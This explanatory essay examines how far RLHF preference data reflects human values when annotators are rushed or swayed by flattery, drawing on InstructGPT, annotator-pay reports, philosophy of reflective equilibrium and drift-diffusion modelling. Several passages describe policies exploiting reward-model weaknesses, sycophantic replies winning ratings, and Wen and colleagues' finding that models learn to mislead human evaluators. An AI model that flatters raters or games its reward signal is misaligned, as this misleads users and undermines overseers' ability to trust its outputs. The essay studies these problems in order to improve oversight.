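# How reliable human feedback is for teaching AI systems our values when the people giving it are hurried or persuaded

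## How human verdicts train an AI system

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. People compare outputs and pick the better one, a second model learns to predict their picks, and the system then learns to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. Developers use RLHF mainly on large language models, which first learn to predict the next word in a text. RLHF helps turn them into assistants that follow instructions. The system's overseers, the people who give the verdicts, may be paid annotators, ordinary users who rate a reply, or the judges of a debate between AI systems.

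Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) exists because many goals are easier to recognise than to write down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot scrambling an egg. It is hard to write a formula that scores the robot's cooking from its sensor readings, but most people can watch two attempts and pick the better one. A system trained on these choices therefore inherits the strengths and flaws of people's judgement. Overseers often decide quickly, and the outputs they judge can contain flattery or persuasive arguments, so it is unclear how far their verdicts can teach a system what people value.

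Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she should move her father into a care home. He is 82, lives alone, has fallen twice since the spring and insists that he will not leave his house. The system produces two replies, and an annotator has one minute to choose between them. Reply A is careful and sound. It suggests finding out why he fell and asking a doctor to review his medicines, compares help at home with residential care, gives weight to the father's wishes, and says that the answer depends on facts she has not mentioned. Reply B is confident and flattering but unsound. It tells her that she is clearly a devoted daughter, that a care home is the only safe choice and that she will feel relieved once she has acted. It gives no reason for ruling out help at home and ignores the father's wishes.

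### From a comparison to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, using a method that became standard. The researchers hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to prompts. The researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked the system's outputs, four to nine at a time, for about 33,000 prompts. Ranking nine outputs produces 36 pairwise comparisons. The researchers used these comparisons to train a reward model, a language model whose last layer they had replaced so that it gives each reply a single number predicting how favourably the contractors would judge it.

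In the last step the team trained the policy, which is the AI system itself, seen as a rule that gives each possible output a probability. The policy answered prompts, the reward model scored the answers instead of the contractors, and training made high-scoring answers more probable. The 31,000 prompts for this step had no human labels. Developers can, however, collect new comparisons of the trained policy's outputs and repeat the last two steps.

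The link between verdicts and scores is a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. If the reward model gives reply A the score r_A and reply B the score r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r_A - r_B)))

Suppose care reply A, which is sound, scores 0.5 and care reply B, which is flattering, scores 1.5. The difference r_A - r_B is -1, so the probability that an annotator chooses A is 1/(1 + exp(1)), or about 0.27. The model predicts that about 27 annotators in 100 will choose the sound reply and 73 the flattering one. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates how likely one is to beat the other.

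A reward model's scores are worked out backwards from annotators' verdicts. If 73 of 100 annotators with a minute each pick B over A, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is the natural logarithm of 73/27, or about 1 in B's favour. The model is fitted only to these picks, with no separate information about whether B is better.

A reward model uses features of the text to score replies that no annotator ever compared. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the simplest version, in which the score is a weighted sum of these features and the weights are fitted by ordinary logistic regression on the feature differences between winning and losing replies. If replies that praise the user tend to win, praise gets a positive weight. A habit that annotators fell into on a few thousand prompts then affects the scores on all the others. Liu and colleagues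 also note that comparisons reveal only differences between scores. Adding ten to the scores of both care replies leaves every prediction the same, so the fitted scores cannot show whether either reply was good enough to send.

Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random. This caps the predicted probability that the person prefers one option at 95%, however large the gap in estimated reward. The assumption accounts for random errors, which scatter around the right verdict and average out as verdicts accumulate. It does not account for systematic errors, which lean one way and remain after averaging, such as those caused by a weakness for flattery that most annotators share.

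The policy does not simply chase the highest score. Developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, so training maximises

expected reward - τ × (divergence from the starting policy)

where the divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence, in full) measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old, and τ sets the price of moving. Liu and colleagues give the reason: a policy free to drift would exploit the reward model's weaknesses instead of improving. The ideal solution multiplies each output's starting probability by exp(r/τ) and rescales. Take a policy that starts out equally likely to give either care reply, and set τ at 0.25. With a gap of 1, reply B ends up exp(4), or about 55, times as likely as reply A, and the policy gives it 98% of the time. A majority of 73% among the annotators has become near-unanimity in the machine. Real training involves vastly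 more than two possible outputs and only approximates this optimum, but the direction is right.

Despite their flaws, human verdicts contain plenty that is worth learning. Labellers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should stick to a supplied text, the InstructGPT models' answers contained made-up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

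### What is wanted, what people approve, what the model predicts

Training on human verdicts involves three quantities that are easy to confuse. The intended reward is what the system ought to earn reward for. Overseer approval is what people approve with the time and information they have. Predicted approval is the reward model's estimate of overseer approval, and it is the only one of the three that training directly increases. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) call them R*, R-human and R-train in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

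One of their tasks shows how the training reward, human verdicts and actual correctness relate. A model wrote programs, which counted as correct if they passed a full set of tests, averaging 34 per problem, that people with no time limit had designed. The human evaluators, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, had ten minutes per program. A pilot study had found that evaluators relied on simple tests of their own, averaging 2.4 per program, so the researchers rewarded the model in training when its program passed the two simplest tests. This reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, where 1 would be perfect. One evaluator's verdicts correlated with another's at 0.63, and actual correctness correlated with the verdicts at 0.49. The training reward therefore predicted an evaluator's verdict nearly as well as another evaluator's verdict did, but the verdicts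 were only a moderate guide to whether the programs worked.

The care question has no set of tests. The nearest thing to an intended reward is its reflective value, meaning what the annotator would endorse with enough time and information, after hearing the opposing case. In the example, the intended reward favours A, while approval after one minute favours B and predicted approval favours B by one point. The reward model accurately predicts approval after one minute. Collecting more comparisons would make those predictions more accurate but would not help the daughter.

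Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged further gaps of this kind. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and the labellers had to guess what those customers wanted. The team put helpfulness first during training, but asked labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, "since this is what we really care about". They also wrote that the result fits the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their labellers and researchers, rather than human values at large.

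### How long a verdict takes

In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, contractors compared pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and took three to five seconds over the average comparison. That pace suited simulated robots and Atari games, and about an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. A person can see at a glance that a robot has fallen over, but needs more than a glance to judge whether an 82-year-old man can go on living alone.

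Raters faced harder questions with language models but did not always get more time to judge the answers. Alba (2023), in *Google’s Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, reported for Bloomberg that documents for outside workers rating the chatbot's answers set deadlines as short as three minutes for auditing an answer. Pay could be as low as $14 an hour, and workers without specific expertise assessed answers on subjects from medication doses to state laws. They were to look for misleading content based on what they knew or a quick web search, and their guidelines stated, "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." One rater, Ed Stackhouse, warned Congress in a letter that the speed of review could make Bard a dangerous product.

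Google rejected the workers' claim that an automated system flagged them for being slow. It said that the ratings did not directly affect its models' output and were far from its only means of promoting accuracy. It also said that some of the workers may have been rating tone or presentation rather than accuracy. That is a fair defence of the workers' diligence, but the data remain a concern because a reward model fitted to ratings of tone will reward tone.

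The work has since become more specialized and better paid. Mercor, which recruits people to train AI systems, pays an average of $105 an hour, according to CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs*, with $50 for generalists and up to $350 for expertise in psychiatry. Better pay has not reliably come with more time per task. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* quotes a communications specialist, under the name Victoria, who had just settled into a project for a leading AI laboratory when the client sharply cut the time allowed per task. Tasks that ran over went unpaid. This is one anonymous account, but the Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on data workers in the United States, also lists time pressure as a problem, along with unclear evaluation metrics and inadequate training.

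IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* reports that a contractor for several firms, speaking to the news site 404 Media, described either choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst output. Christiano and colleagues' 10% allowance was made for random errors, not deliberate ones, although a lone saboteur among thousands of annotators would barely affect the fit.

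The one minute in the care example is an assumption, well above the few seconds for the robot clips and below the tightest deadline in Google's documents. An adult reading at an ordinary 240 words a minute needs two and a half minutes to read two 300-word replies, so an annotator with one minute will skim.

### How often annotators agree

Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. Labellers who had produced none of the training data agreed with one another 77.3% of the time. Reward models predicted a labeller's choices about as well as another labeller would, with 72.4% accuracy for labellers whose choices they had trained on and 69.6% for other labellers.

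Labellers who agree with each other only 73% of the time can still be right about five times out of six. If every comparison has a right answer, each labeller finds it with the same probability p, and their mistakes are independent, then two labellers agree with probability p² + (1 - p)², the chance that both are right or both are wrong. For this to equal 0.726, p must be about 0.84.

Treating agreement as a sign of accuracy assumes that annotators make mistakes independently, and that assumption can fail. Suppose 90 of 100 annotators fall for the flattering care reply. Two annotators picked at random will agree 82% of the time, more often than in either InstructGPT group, even though 90% of the annotators are wrong. High agreement can come from good judges or from judges who all make the same mistake.

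Low agreement between raters can be hard to interpret, and more time or expertise may not raise it. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 AI-written replies to mental-health prompts, using a shared rubric. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from the replies rather than from who is rating them. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, depending on the aspect of the reply being rated, below the usual minimum of 0.40. Agreement was lowest on suicide and self-harm. Some psychiatrists also scored consistently higher than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, each defended a coherent clinical outlook. One prioritized safety, another keeping the patient engaged, and the third cultural context.

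Three raters are very few, and scores on a scale are not comparable with the percentages from InstructGPT. Still, the finding matters for a question like the daughter's, where thoughtful people weigh a parent's safety against his independence differently. Averaging the raters' verdicts produces a compromise that may match no rater's view. Outsiders often cannot tell how large the problem is because, as Jafari and colleagues note, a review of major RLHF papers found that most method sections leave out agreement figures.

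### The place of human verdicts in current training

AI systems now learn from other signals as well as human comparisons. Liu and colleagues still treat the InstructGPT pipeline as the standard framework, but they cover several departures from it. Direct preference optimization trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, so it relies on the same human verdicts and inherits their faults. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback uses a model's verdicts instead. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards needs no judge when a program can check the result, such as whether a sum is correct or code passes its tests.

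Automatic checks replace hurried human judges for much of mathematics and programming, but they are only as good as what they check. The two-test reward in Wen and colleagues' experiment was fully automatic, yet it reflected the evaluators' shortcuts. AI feedback is fast and cheap, but people still have to decide what the judging model should look for, and a model trained on human verdicts may have learned their biases.

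AI laboratories still buy human judgement on a large scale. Mercor, whose clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic, hired more than 30,000 contractors in 2025, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*. IBTimes Australia, citing 404 Media, reports that some OpenAI projects have over 10,000 contractors. On Project Lily, contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and score the replies for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), among other things. These figures measure demand for contractors, not how much their verdicts influence any given model, and much of the work consists of writing prompts or correcting answers rather than choosing between two replies. But no program can check whether a daughter should move her father into care, so the reward for that kind of advice has to come from a person's judgement or from a model that stands in for a person.

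## What it means for a verdict to reflect someone's values

An annotator who picks the flattering reply about care after one minute has stated a preference. To call her choice a mistake about her own values, we need a standard other than the choice. By most of the standards that philosophers and AI researchers have proposed, a verdict reflects someone's values if she would give it under better conditions. The standards differ on what those conditions are, and critics doubt that better conditions would produce a single answer.

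### Good conditions for judging

John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that moral reasoning should start from considered judgements, the ones in which a person's moral sense is least likely to be distorted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* gives his three conditions for such judgements. The person must be able to reach the right decision, which includes being reasonably well informed. She must be in a fit state, not frightened or upset. And she must want to get it right, with nothing to gain or lose from the answer. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* adds tiredness and intoxication to the states that distort judgement.

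The annotator in the care example is calm and has no stake in where the old man lives, but she fails the condition on information because she can't read both replies in one minute. The daughter knows her father, his house and how he fell, but she is frightened, and one of the answers would greatly relieve her. Neither woman is giving a considered judgement, so a developer who replaced paid annotators with users would exchange one defect for another.

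Rawls also set aside judgements that people make hesitantly or hold with little confidence. Applying that rule here could discard votes for reply A, the sound one. Reply B is simple and certain, so an annotator can choose it without hesitating, whereas the answer in reply A depends on missing facts, which may leave its supporters unsure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports objections of this kind from Joseph Raz and Carl Knight. People may well abandon a weakly held judgement on reflection, but that is no reason to exclude it beforehand, and excluding it can increase the distortion.

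Considered judgements are only the starting point of Rawls's method. The person looks for principles that fit them, hears arguments for and against those principles, and revises principles or judgements until they agree. Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium. It is narrow if she only smooths out inconsistencies in her first opinions, and wide if she also considers rival principles and what is known about the world. The daughter might start from two convictions that conflict in this case, that her father must be safe and that a competent adult decides where he lives. She might settle on the principle that safety comes first only when he cannot understand the risk, and would then have to find out whether he understands it. Rawls doubted that anyone could consider every relevant principle and argument, so in practice a person can only move closer to wide equilibrium.

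### What a better-informed person would want

Other philosophers have defined the standard by information. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person brings the relevant available facts to mind repeatedly, vividly and at the right moments. He ruled out other influences, such as a speaker's prestige or loaded language. By this standard, the annotator's preference for reply B counts only if it would survive vividly picturing the father in a home he begged not to enter and considering the facts about help at home, without any influence from the reply's praise or confident tone.

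In Peter Railton's 1986 version, the informed person is an adviser. What is good for someone is what she would want her actual self to want if she were fully and vividly informed and made no errors of reasoning. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk without knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids. The adviser's role also matters in the care example. A fully informed daughter would have no use for reply A, since she would already know why her father fell and what home help costs. But she would want her actual self to receive it, because she could use it to work out what to find out.

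In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a standard for humanity as a whole. A very powerful AI system, he argued, should work out what people would wish for if they had more knowledge, could think faster, had become more like the people they hoped to be, and had developed further together. It should act only where those wishes converge. On the care question, people changed in these ways might well agree that advice should not ignore the old man's wishes, but they would be much less likely to agree on whether he should move.

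In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell define human values, with machine learning in mind, as whatever causes people to choose one option over another, "suitably corrected by reflection", with allowance for differences between groups. The correction has to deal with biases, missing expertise and limits on how much a person can think through. They also note that the right answer sometimes depends on a community's customs. They suggest defining alignment in terms of the answer a person would give after someone had pointed out her biases, given her access to all the world's knowledge and let her think for as long as she liked. This definition starts from the choices that RLHF already collects and treats reflection as a correction to them. For the care replies, the annotator's choice of B reflects her values to the extent that she would still make it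 after learning what B left out.

Irving and Askell call this reflective equilibrium, although it is closer to Railton's informed adviser than to Rawls's adjustment of principles and judgements. They also say it is unclear whether the idea is well defined for real people.

### Whether reflection leads anywhere definite

One reason for doubt is that the order in which a person considers things may affect her conclusion. Suppose the daughter first hears a nurse describe what a broken hip does to a man of 82, and later hears her father explain what the house means to him. She might decide on residential care. Had she heard her father first, she might have decided on help at home and then taken the nurse's warning as a reason to fit handrails. Philosophers who use Rawls's method disagree about how far a person may move from her initial beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,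 Michael DePaul allows for something like a conversion, in which she comes to reject most of what she first believed. The more freely she may revise her beliefs, the more the order can affect her conclusion.

Yudkowsky's proposal deals with this by not acting where the extrapolated wishes diverge. Irving and Askell also expect disagreement to persist after reflection, both between people and between cultures. They want a system to recognise such cases and either choose something acceptable to all sides or leave the matter to further human deliberation. Training on verdicts can also avoid this problem, because an annotator judges replies, and a reply can have a clear reflective value even when the decision it concerns does not. Whether the daughter ends up choosing residential care or help at home, she can see that reply B gave no reason for ruling out the alternative.

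Full-information accounts face another difficulty when they require vivid information. Such information can change a person's verdict. The journalist Christopher Hitchens knew how waterboarding worked, but he called it torture only after undergoing it himself in 2008. However, if being fully informed means knowing what each option is like from the inside, the informed person has to have lived many lives. David Sobel argued in 1994 that no single point of view can take them all in. For someone who has known only Amish life, not knowing any other is part of what that life is like. Living the lives one after another does not help, because the earlier ones affect how the later ones are experienced. Connie Rosati added in 1995 that a person who had absorbed so much would have a different character, and asked why the actual person should accept this stranger's preferences as authoritative.

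Railton's adviser partly meets this objection, since the adviser has to consider the actual person's circumstances. But an adviser who has changed beyond recognition may no longer care about what mattered to the person she is advising. A less demanding standard is safer. A daughter who has spoken to the doctor, visited two care homes and spent an evening discussing the decision with her father is still recognisably herself. She could also say in advance which of these experiences she would trust to improve her judgement, which would give her later verdict some authority over the earlier one. Reflective value is a standard of this kind. It requires only enough time, enough information and a hearing for the opposing case, though "enough" has no exact meaning until someone defines it for a particular question.

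The economist Robert Sugden, as quoted by Irving and Askell, rejects the idea that a human being is a rational agent trapped inside an "error-prone psychological shell". The same psychology produces a person's preferences and their errors, so removing the errors may not reveal a true preference underneath. The daughter leans one way if she thinks of the move as getting her father somewhere safe, and the other way if she thinks of it as taking him out of his home. Both descriptions are accurate, so it is hard to say which one she would drop if her errors were corrected.

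Sugden's objection succeeds against the view that reflection uncovers a preference that was there all along. It is weaker against a standard based on what the actual person, with her untidy psychology, says after a fair procedure. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that people build preferences out of reasons and values in three stages. They evaluate the options in several respects, weigh those evaluations against one another where they can, and then decide. This process can be done well or badly. An annotator who had time to notice the warmth of reply B but not its missing reasons weighed too few things, whether or not she already had a finished preference. Sugden's point does establish that choosing the procedure is itself a judgement about values, and a developer should defend it as one.

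Reflection can also be more dangerous than gut feeling. A person may reason her way to a theory that killing a whole class of people would create a better society, and her feeling that killing them is wrong may be the only thing stopping her. On this view, instinct is a safety check on reasoning. The usual reply is that instincts formed in a narrow range of situations and are a poor guide outside it. If a computer game accidentally produced creatures that seemed able to suffer, few people could rely on instinct to judge whether it was all right to switch the game off.

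Both points are sound, and together they suggest using each kind of judgement to check the other. Rawls's method already does this. A person accepts a principle, however elegant, only once their own judgements come to agree with it, so a strong feeling that something is wrong counts against a theory that permits it. A quick verdict can therefore be sound, as when an annotator recoils at once from reply B because it never mentions what the father wants. The question for training is how often quick and considered verdicts agree.

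### When there is no settled view to report

Sugden's doubt is partly empirical, and psychologists and political scientists have gathered evidence on it since the 1960s. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies that evidence to AI training, relying in particular on two older ideas.

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that when surveys asked the same people the same political questions at different times, their answers on several issues correlated only weakly. He concluded that many respondents had no opinion and answered anyway. Such answers are called non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and the pattern of answers changes sharply when a survey offers "I don't know" as an option.

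The psychologist Paul Slovic's idea of constructed preferences, set out in 1995, is that people who care about a question but have no ready-made answer assemble one from whatever considerations stand out at the time. In experiments that he and Sarah Lichtenstein published in 1971, people choosing between two gambles often took the one with the better chance of winning, yet put a higher price on the one with the bigger prize. Which gamble they preferred depended on whether the researchers asked them to choose or to set a price. Wording can also change what people choose, as when they hear of a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% death rate, though the two describe the same facts.

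A reward model cannot distinguish these cases from firm opinions. In the care example, 73 of 100 annotators pick reply B. That could mean that 73 people firmly prefer B and 27 firmly prefer A, or that all 100 are deciding on the spot, each with a 73% chance of picking B. The fitted gap between the scores is about 1 either way. Asking everyone a second time would distinguish the two possibilities, because annotators with firm preferences would all repeat their choice, while those who decided afresh each time would repeat it only 0.73² + 0.27², or 61%, of the time.

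Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' responses into four kinds. To illustrate them, they searched PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbot replies on a 100-point scale, and found 44 cases where the same person had rated an identical reply to an identical prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart.

| Kind of response | What lies behind it | Example from PRISM | Share of the 44 cases | Suggested treatment |
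|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No view at all | A polite answer to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 | 57% | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | A view assembled on the spot | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | 32% | Ask in a better way, interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | A misread or misunderstood task | A reply that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 | 9% | Repair the task or screen annotators |
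| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though it may still be unsettled | Agreement with a claim about people who lead insurrections, scored 63 and 85 | 2% | Use for training |

The shares describe only ratings that had already proved inconsistent, so they do not mean that 57% of all annotations are empty. The sorting also depended on the researchers' own opinion of whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about the content. It is also uncertain how common inconsistency is. In the paper's main count for PRISM, 136 of 683 closely matching pairs (20%) had gaps of at least 15 points, but in a check on a much larger pool of pairs, 55% did.

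The paper proposes four tests of an annotator's consistency. The first is to have her rate the same item again later, and low agreement between the ratings suggests a non-attitude. The second is to have her rate a reworded version with the same meaning, and a different rating suggests a constructed preference. The third is to show her the two replies in the opposite order, and a changed verdict suggests that she is doing just enough to finish the task. The fourth is to have her judge several different items that involve the same value, and incoherent verdicts may mean either that she has no position or that she has one and it is still unsettled.

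To examine the effect of wording, the team used the dataset from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. Three pairs of prompts made the same request in different words. In 16.7% of cases, an annotator's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's safety controls and 0 to the same request phrased differently. There were only three pairs, and one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, but a 100-point difference is hard to explain as a considered change of mind.

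Ghafouri and colleagues report that leaving out inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict, harmful or harmless, for 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts and shifted mean ratings by 13.2 points. Their appendix supports smaller numbers. The team repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and compared the majorities from the whole group with those from its more consistent half. The label flipped for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%). It flipped for 11 prompts when they used only the less consistent half, and the two counts have to be added to reach 28 prompts, or 18.7%. The 13.2 points is the gap between the average ratings of the two halves, so dropping one half would move the overall average by about 6.6.

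It is also doubtful whether the people they left out were inconsistent. The measure behind this result compares the spread of an annotator's ratings of different prompts on one theme, such as self-harm, with the spread of random sets of her ratings. It does not use repeated ratings. If the two spreads are about equal, the researchers infer that her preferences are weakly structured or absent. But Li and colleagues had chosen prompts that range from harmless to plainly harmful, so an annotator who rated strictly by severity, and who would give identical ratings next month, could show as much spread within a theme as outside it. An annotator who gave 90 to everything that mentioned self-harm would look very consistent. Li and colleagues had also filled the dataset with borderline cases, where a majority of five flips easily. The result shows that harm labels can depend on whose ratings a developer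 keeps, but not that the excluded annotators had no real opinion.

Li and colleagues interpret variation in the same ratings more generously, as a sign that people differ in their values. People with more experience of online abuse rated the prompts as more harmful, and more educated people rated them as less harmful. But the traits they measured, taken individually, explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, compared with 27% for features of the prompts. These results are compatible with both interpretations. A developer who wants to respect disagreement needs to know which disagreements would persist if the same people rated the prompts again.

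Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that consistency is necessary for a valid verdict but not sufficient. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every consistency test, but their verdicts will measure something other than what the developer intended. Likewise, an annotator who is reliably swayed by flattery will choose the more flattering reply both today and next week, whichever order the replies appear in, and the tests will classify her choice as a genuine preference.

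### Present instructions and the norms of a role

An AI system may not need anyone's reflective values. In 2018 Paul Christiano, who led the early work on learning from human comparisons, proposed a narrower target called intent alignment, under which a system is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what she wants it to do. A good assistant carries out a request without first working out what an employer would believe after long reflection. Intent alignment also guards against paternalism, since a system that served the daughter's idealised self might overrule what she actually wants.

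This is a good argument about how an assistant should behave, but it doesn't solve the problem of training. The daughter wants help with a decision, and she can misjudge whether a reply has helped, especially when she has only a minute and has just been complimented. If a developer trains on her rating, the system learns to produce what she rates highly, and intent alignment then needs some way to distinguish that from what she asked for. A little reflection would be enough, because she would only have to notice that the reply ruled out home help without giving a reason, not settle how much safety is worth in general.

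Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want to replace preferences as the target altogether. They accept that aiming at what people would prefer if they knew more deals with preferences that change through learning. It does not deal with changes in a person's values, because neither the earlier nor the later values need be better informed. They add that people cannot always compare values. A person choosing between a free country where she will be poor and a secure one without political rights may prefer neither without being indifferent. They accept a single reward score for narrow tasks like buying groceries or checking homework, where people readily trade one value against another. For a general assistant, they propose aligning it with the norms of its role, which everyone with a stake in it should negotiate and agree on.

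Role norms suit the care example well. A good adviser does not dismiss an option without giving a reason, says which missing facts would change the answer, and considers the person whose life is at issue. Reply A satisfies these norms and reply B breaks them, whatever the daughter decides. The norms also protect the father, whose interests her reflective values might leave out. An annotator can check some of these norms quickly. Checking whether a reply gives any reason against home help takes less time than deciding which of two replies is better overall.

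If the people negotiating norms for an assistant's role are hurried, or if the most persuasive party prevails, the agreement will have the same flaws as a hurried verdict. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that people readily endorse abstract principles they have never seriously considered, and that "AI should be honest" might get a different level of support than "AI should not deceive users". Norms for a role are still probably the better target for what an assistant should do, especially where people remain divided after reflection. But we need reflective value to judge whether to trust people's support for a norm, or their verdict that a reply meets it.

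### A test that an experiment could apply

An experiment can't give an annotator all the world's knowledge, but it can compare her hurried verdict with one she gives under conditions that are better by every account above. Irving and Askell suggest asking her whether she prefers A or B in light of a particular argument, rather than just "Do you prefer A or B?" A single argument might simply persuade her, so a fair test has to include the best case for each side.

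For the care replies, the experiment could run as follows:

1. Each annotator chooses between A and B in one minute, as she would at work.
2. In a later session, after enough other items to blur her memory, she chooses again under the same time limit, with the replies in the opposite order.
3. On another day she chooses with no time limit, after reading checked facts about falls, home help and residential care, and the strongest case for each reply. Half the annotators read the case for A first and half the case for B.
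4. Some days later she chooses once more, without the arguments in front of her, and says whether she regards the slower conditions as a better way to decide.

The slower verdict is a proxy for her reflective value if she still holds it at the final session, if she endorses the conditions under which she reached it, and if the order of the arguments makes no difference between the two groups. Her explanation of the verdict is weaker evidence, because people sometimes defend choices they never made.

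The repeated one-minute verdicts show how much of any mismatch is random error. Suppose that 85% of annotators give the same verdict both times. If every quick verdict had the same independent chance of differing from what the annotator would endorse on reflection, about 92% of quick verdicts should match the slower ones, by the formula used earlier for agreement between labellers. If only 60% match, random error cannot account for the gap. If nearly all the changes also go from the flattering reply to the sound one, the quick verdicts contain a systematic error.

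Such a test is too expensive to run on every comparison in a training set, but developers could run it on a sample from each type of question to see where quick verdicts match the slower ones. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 annotation job would cost $250, while a thorough study with retests, rewordings and interviews would roughly double the cost of the job. If annotators in the slower test move to reply A whichever case they read first, their one-minute votes for B misrepresented their values. If they split according to which case came first, the pair has no settled answer, and developers should not train a reward model on it as though it had one.

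## What time pressure does to a judgement

A hurried judgement is one that someone makes before weighing everything she would have weighed with more time. Hurry can add random errors, which would average out with more annotators, or a systematic error, which would remain. In one model from psychology, the same lack of time can produce either kind of error.

### How evidence builds up to a choice

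The drift-diffusion model, which Roger Ratcliff proposed in 1978, treats a choice between two options as a running tally of evidence. For the two care replies it works like this:

1. The tally starts at zero if the annotator has no initial leaning. Positive values favour reply A, the sound one, and negative values favour reply B, the flattering one.
2. As she reads, the tally drifts at an average rate v. If what she reads favours A on balance, v is positive, and the plainer A's advantage, the larger v is.
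3. Random noise, with a variance of one per unit of time, pushes the tally up and down along the way. She misreads a sentence, or her attention wanders.
4. She stops when the tally reaches +a and picks A, or when it reaches -a and picks B. The boundary a is the amount of evidence she demands before committing herself, and hurry lowers it.

Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, apply the model to the kind of comparison that trains AI systems, and set v equal to the difference in reward between the two options. From a neutral start, the chance that the annotator picks the better reply is

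P(better reply) = 1/(1 + exp(-2av))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with 2av in place of the difference between two scores. The score gap that a reward model learns from people's verdicts therefore depends on both how much better one reply is and how much evidence people required before choosing.

Nobody has measured v or a for the care replies, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose v is 0.5. An annotator with a free afternoon demands a lot of evidence (a = 2) and picks the sound reply with probability 0.88. If she has only one minute, she lowers a to 0.5, and the probability drops to 0.62. The average decision time in the model, a × tanh(av)/v, falls from 3.05 units to 0.24, so she decides about twelve times as fast.

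If 25 hurried annotators judge the pair, on average between 15 and 16 of them pick the sound reply, and the majority picks it in about 90% of such panels. With 101 annotators, the majority picks it in over 99% of panels. Their mistakes are random errors, because each annotator is more likely to be right than wrong and makes mistakes independently of the others.

Averaging the verdicts shows which reply is better, but not by how much. The fitted gap between the scores is 2 for unhurried annotators and 0.5 for hurried ones, however many of them vote. A policy trained on the hurried verdicts, with the same penalty for drifting as in the earlier example (τ = 0.25), would still give the sound reply 88% of the time.

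Wang and Zaman (2016), in *Learning Preferences and User Engagement Using Choice and Time Data*, asked 42 students supervised by a researcher and 164 unsupervised online workers to choose between pairs of famous mathematicians, films, musicians and landmarks. The online workers took 2.11 seconds per choice on average, and the students took 3.18. The less popular item in a pair won an average of 30% of the online workers' votes and 21% of the students'; choosing at random would give 50%. The online workers may have needed less evidence before clicking. But the researchers did not assign people to the two groups at random, and a group with more varied tastes would also have split its votes more evenly.

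### When a first impression comes before the evidence

Reply B opens by telling the daughter that she is clearly devoted. An annotator reads that in the first few seconds, before she has met a reason for or against anything, and it may leave her leaning towards B. In the model, the tally then starts below zero, at a point z. The chance that she picks the better reply becomes

P(better reply) = (1 - exp(-2v(z + a)))/(1 - exp(-4va))

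When z is -0.3 and v is still 0.5, the probability that an annotator picks the sound reply is 0.83 if they are unhurried, only slightly lower than before, but 0.29 if they are hurried.

| First impression | Evidence demanded | Chance that one annotator picks the sound reply | Average number out of 25 | Chance that most of the 25 pick it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (z = 0) | a = 2 (unhurried) | 0.88 | 22 | over 99.9% |
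| None (z = 0) | a = 0.5 (hurried) | 0.62 | 15.6 | 90% |
| Favours the flattering reply (z = -0.3) | a = 2 (unhurried) | 0.83 | 20.8 | over 99.9% |
| Favours the flattering reply (z = -0.3) | a = 0.5 (hurried) | 0.29 | 7.2 | 1% |

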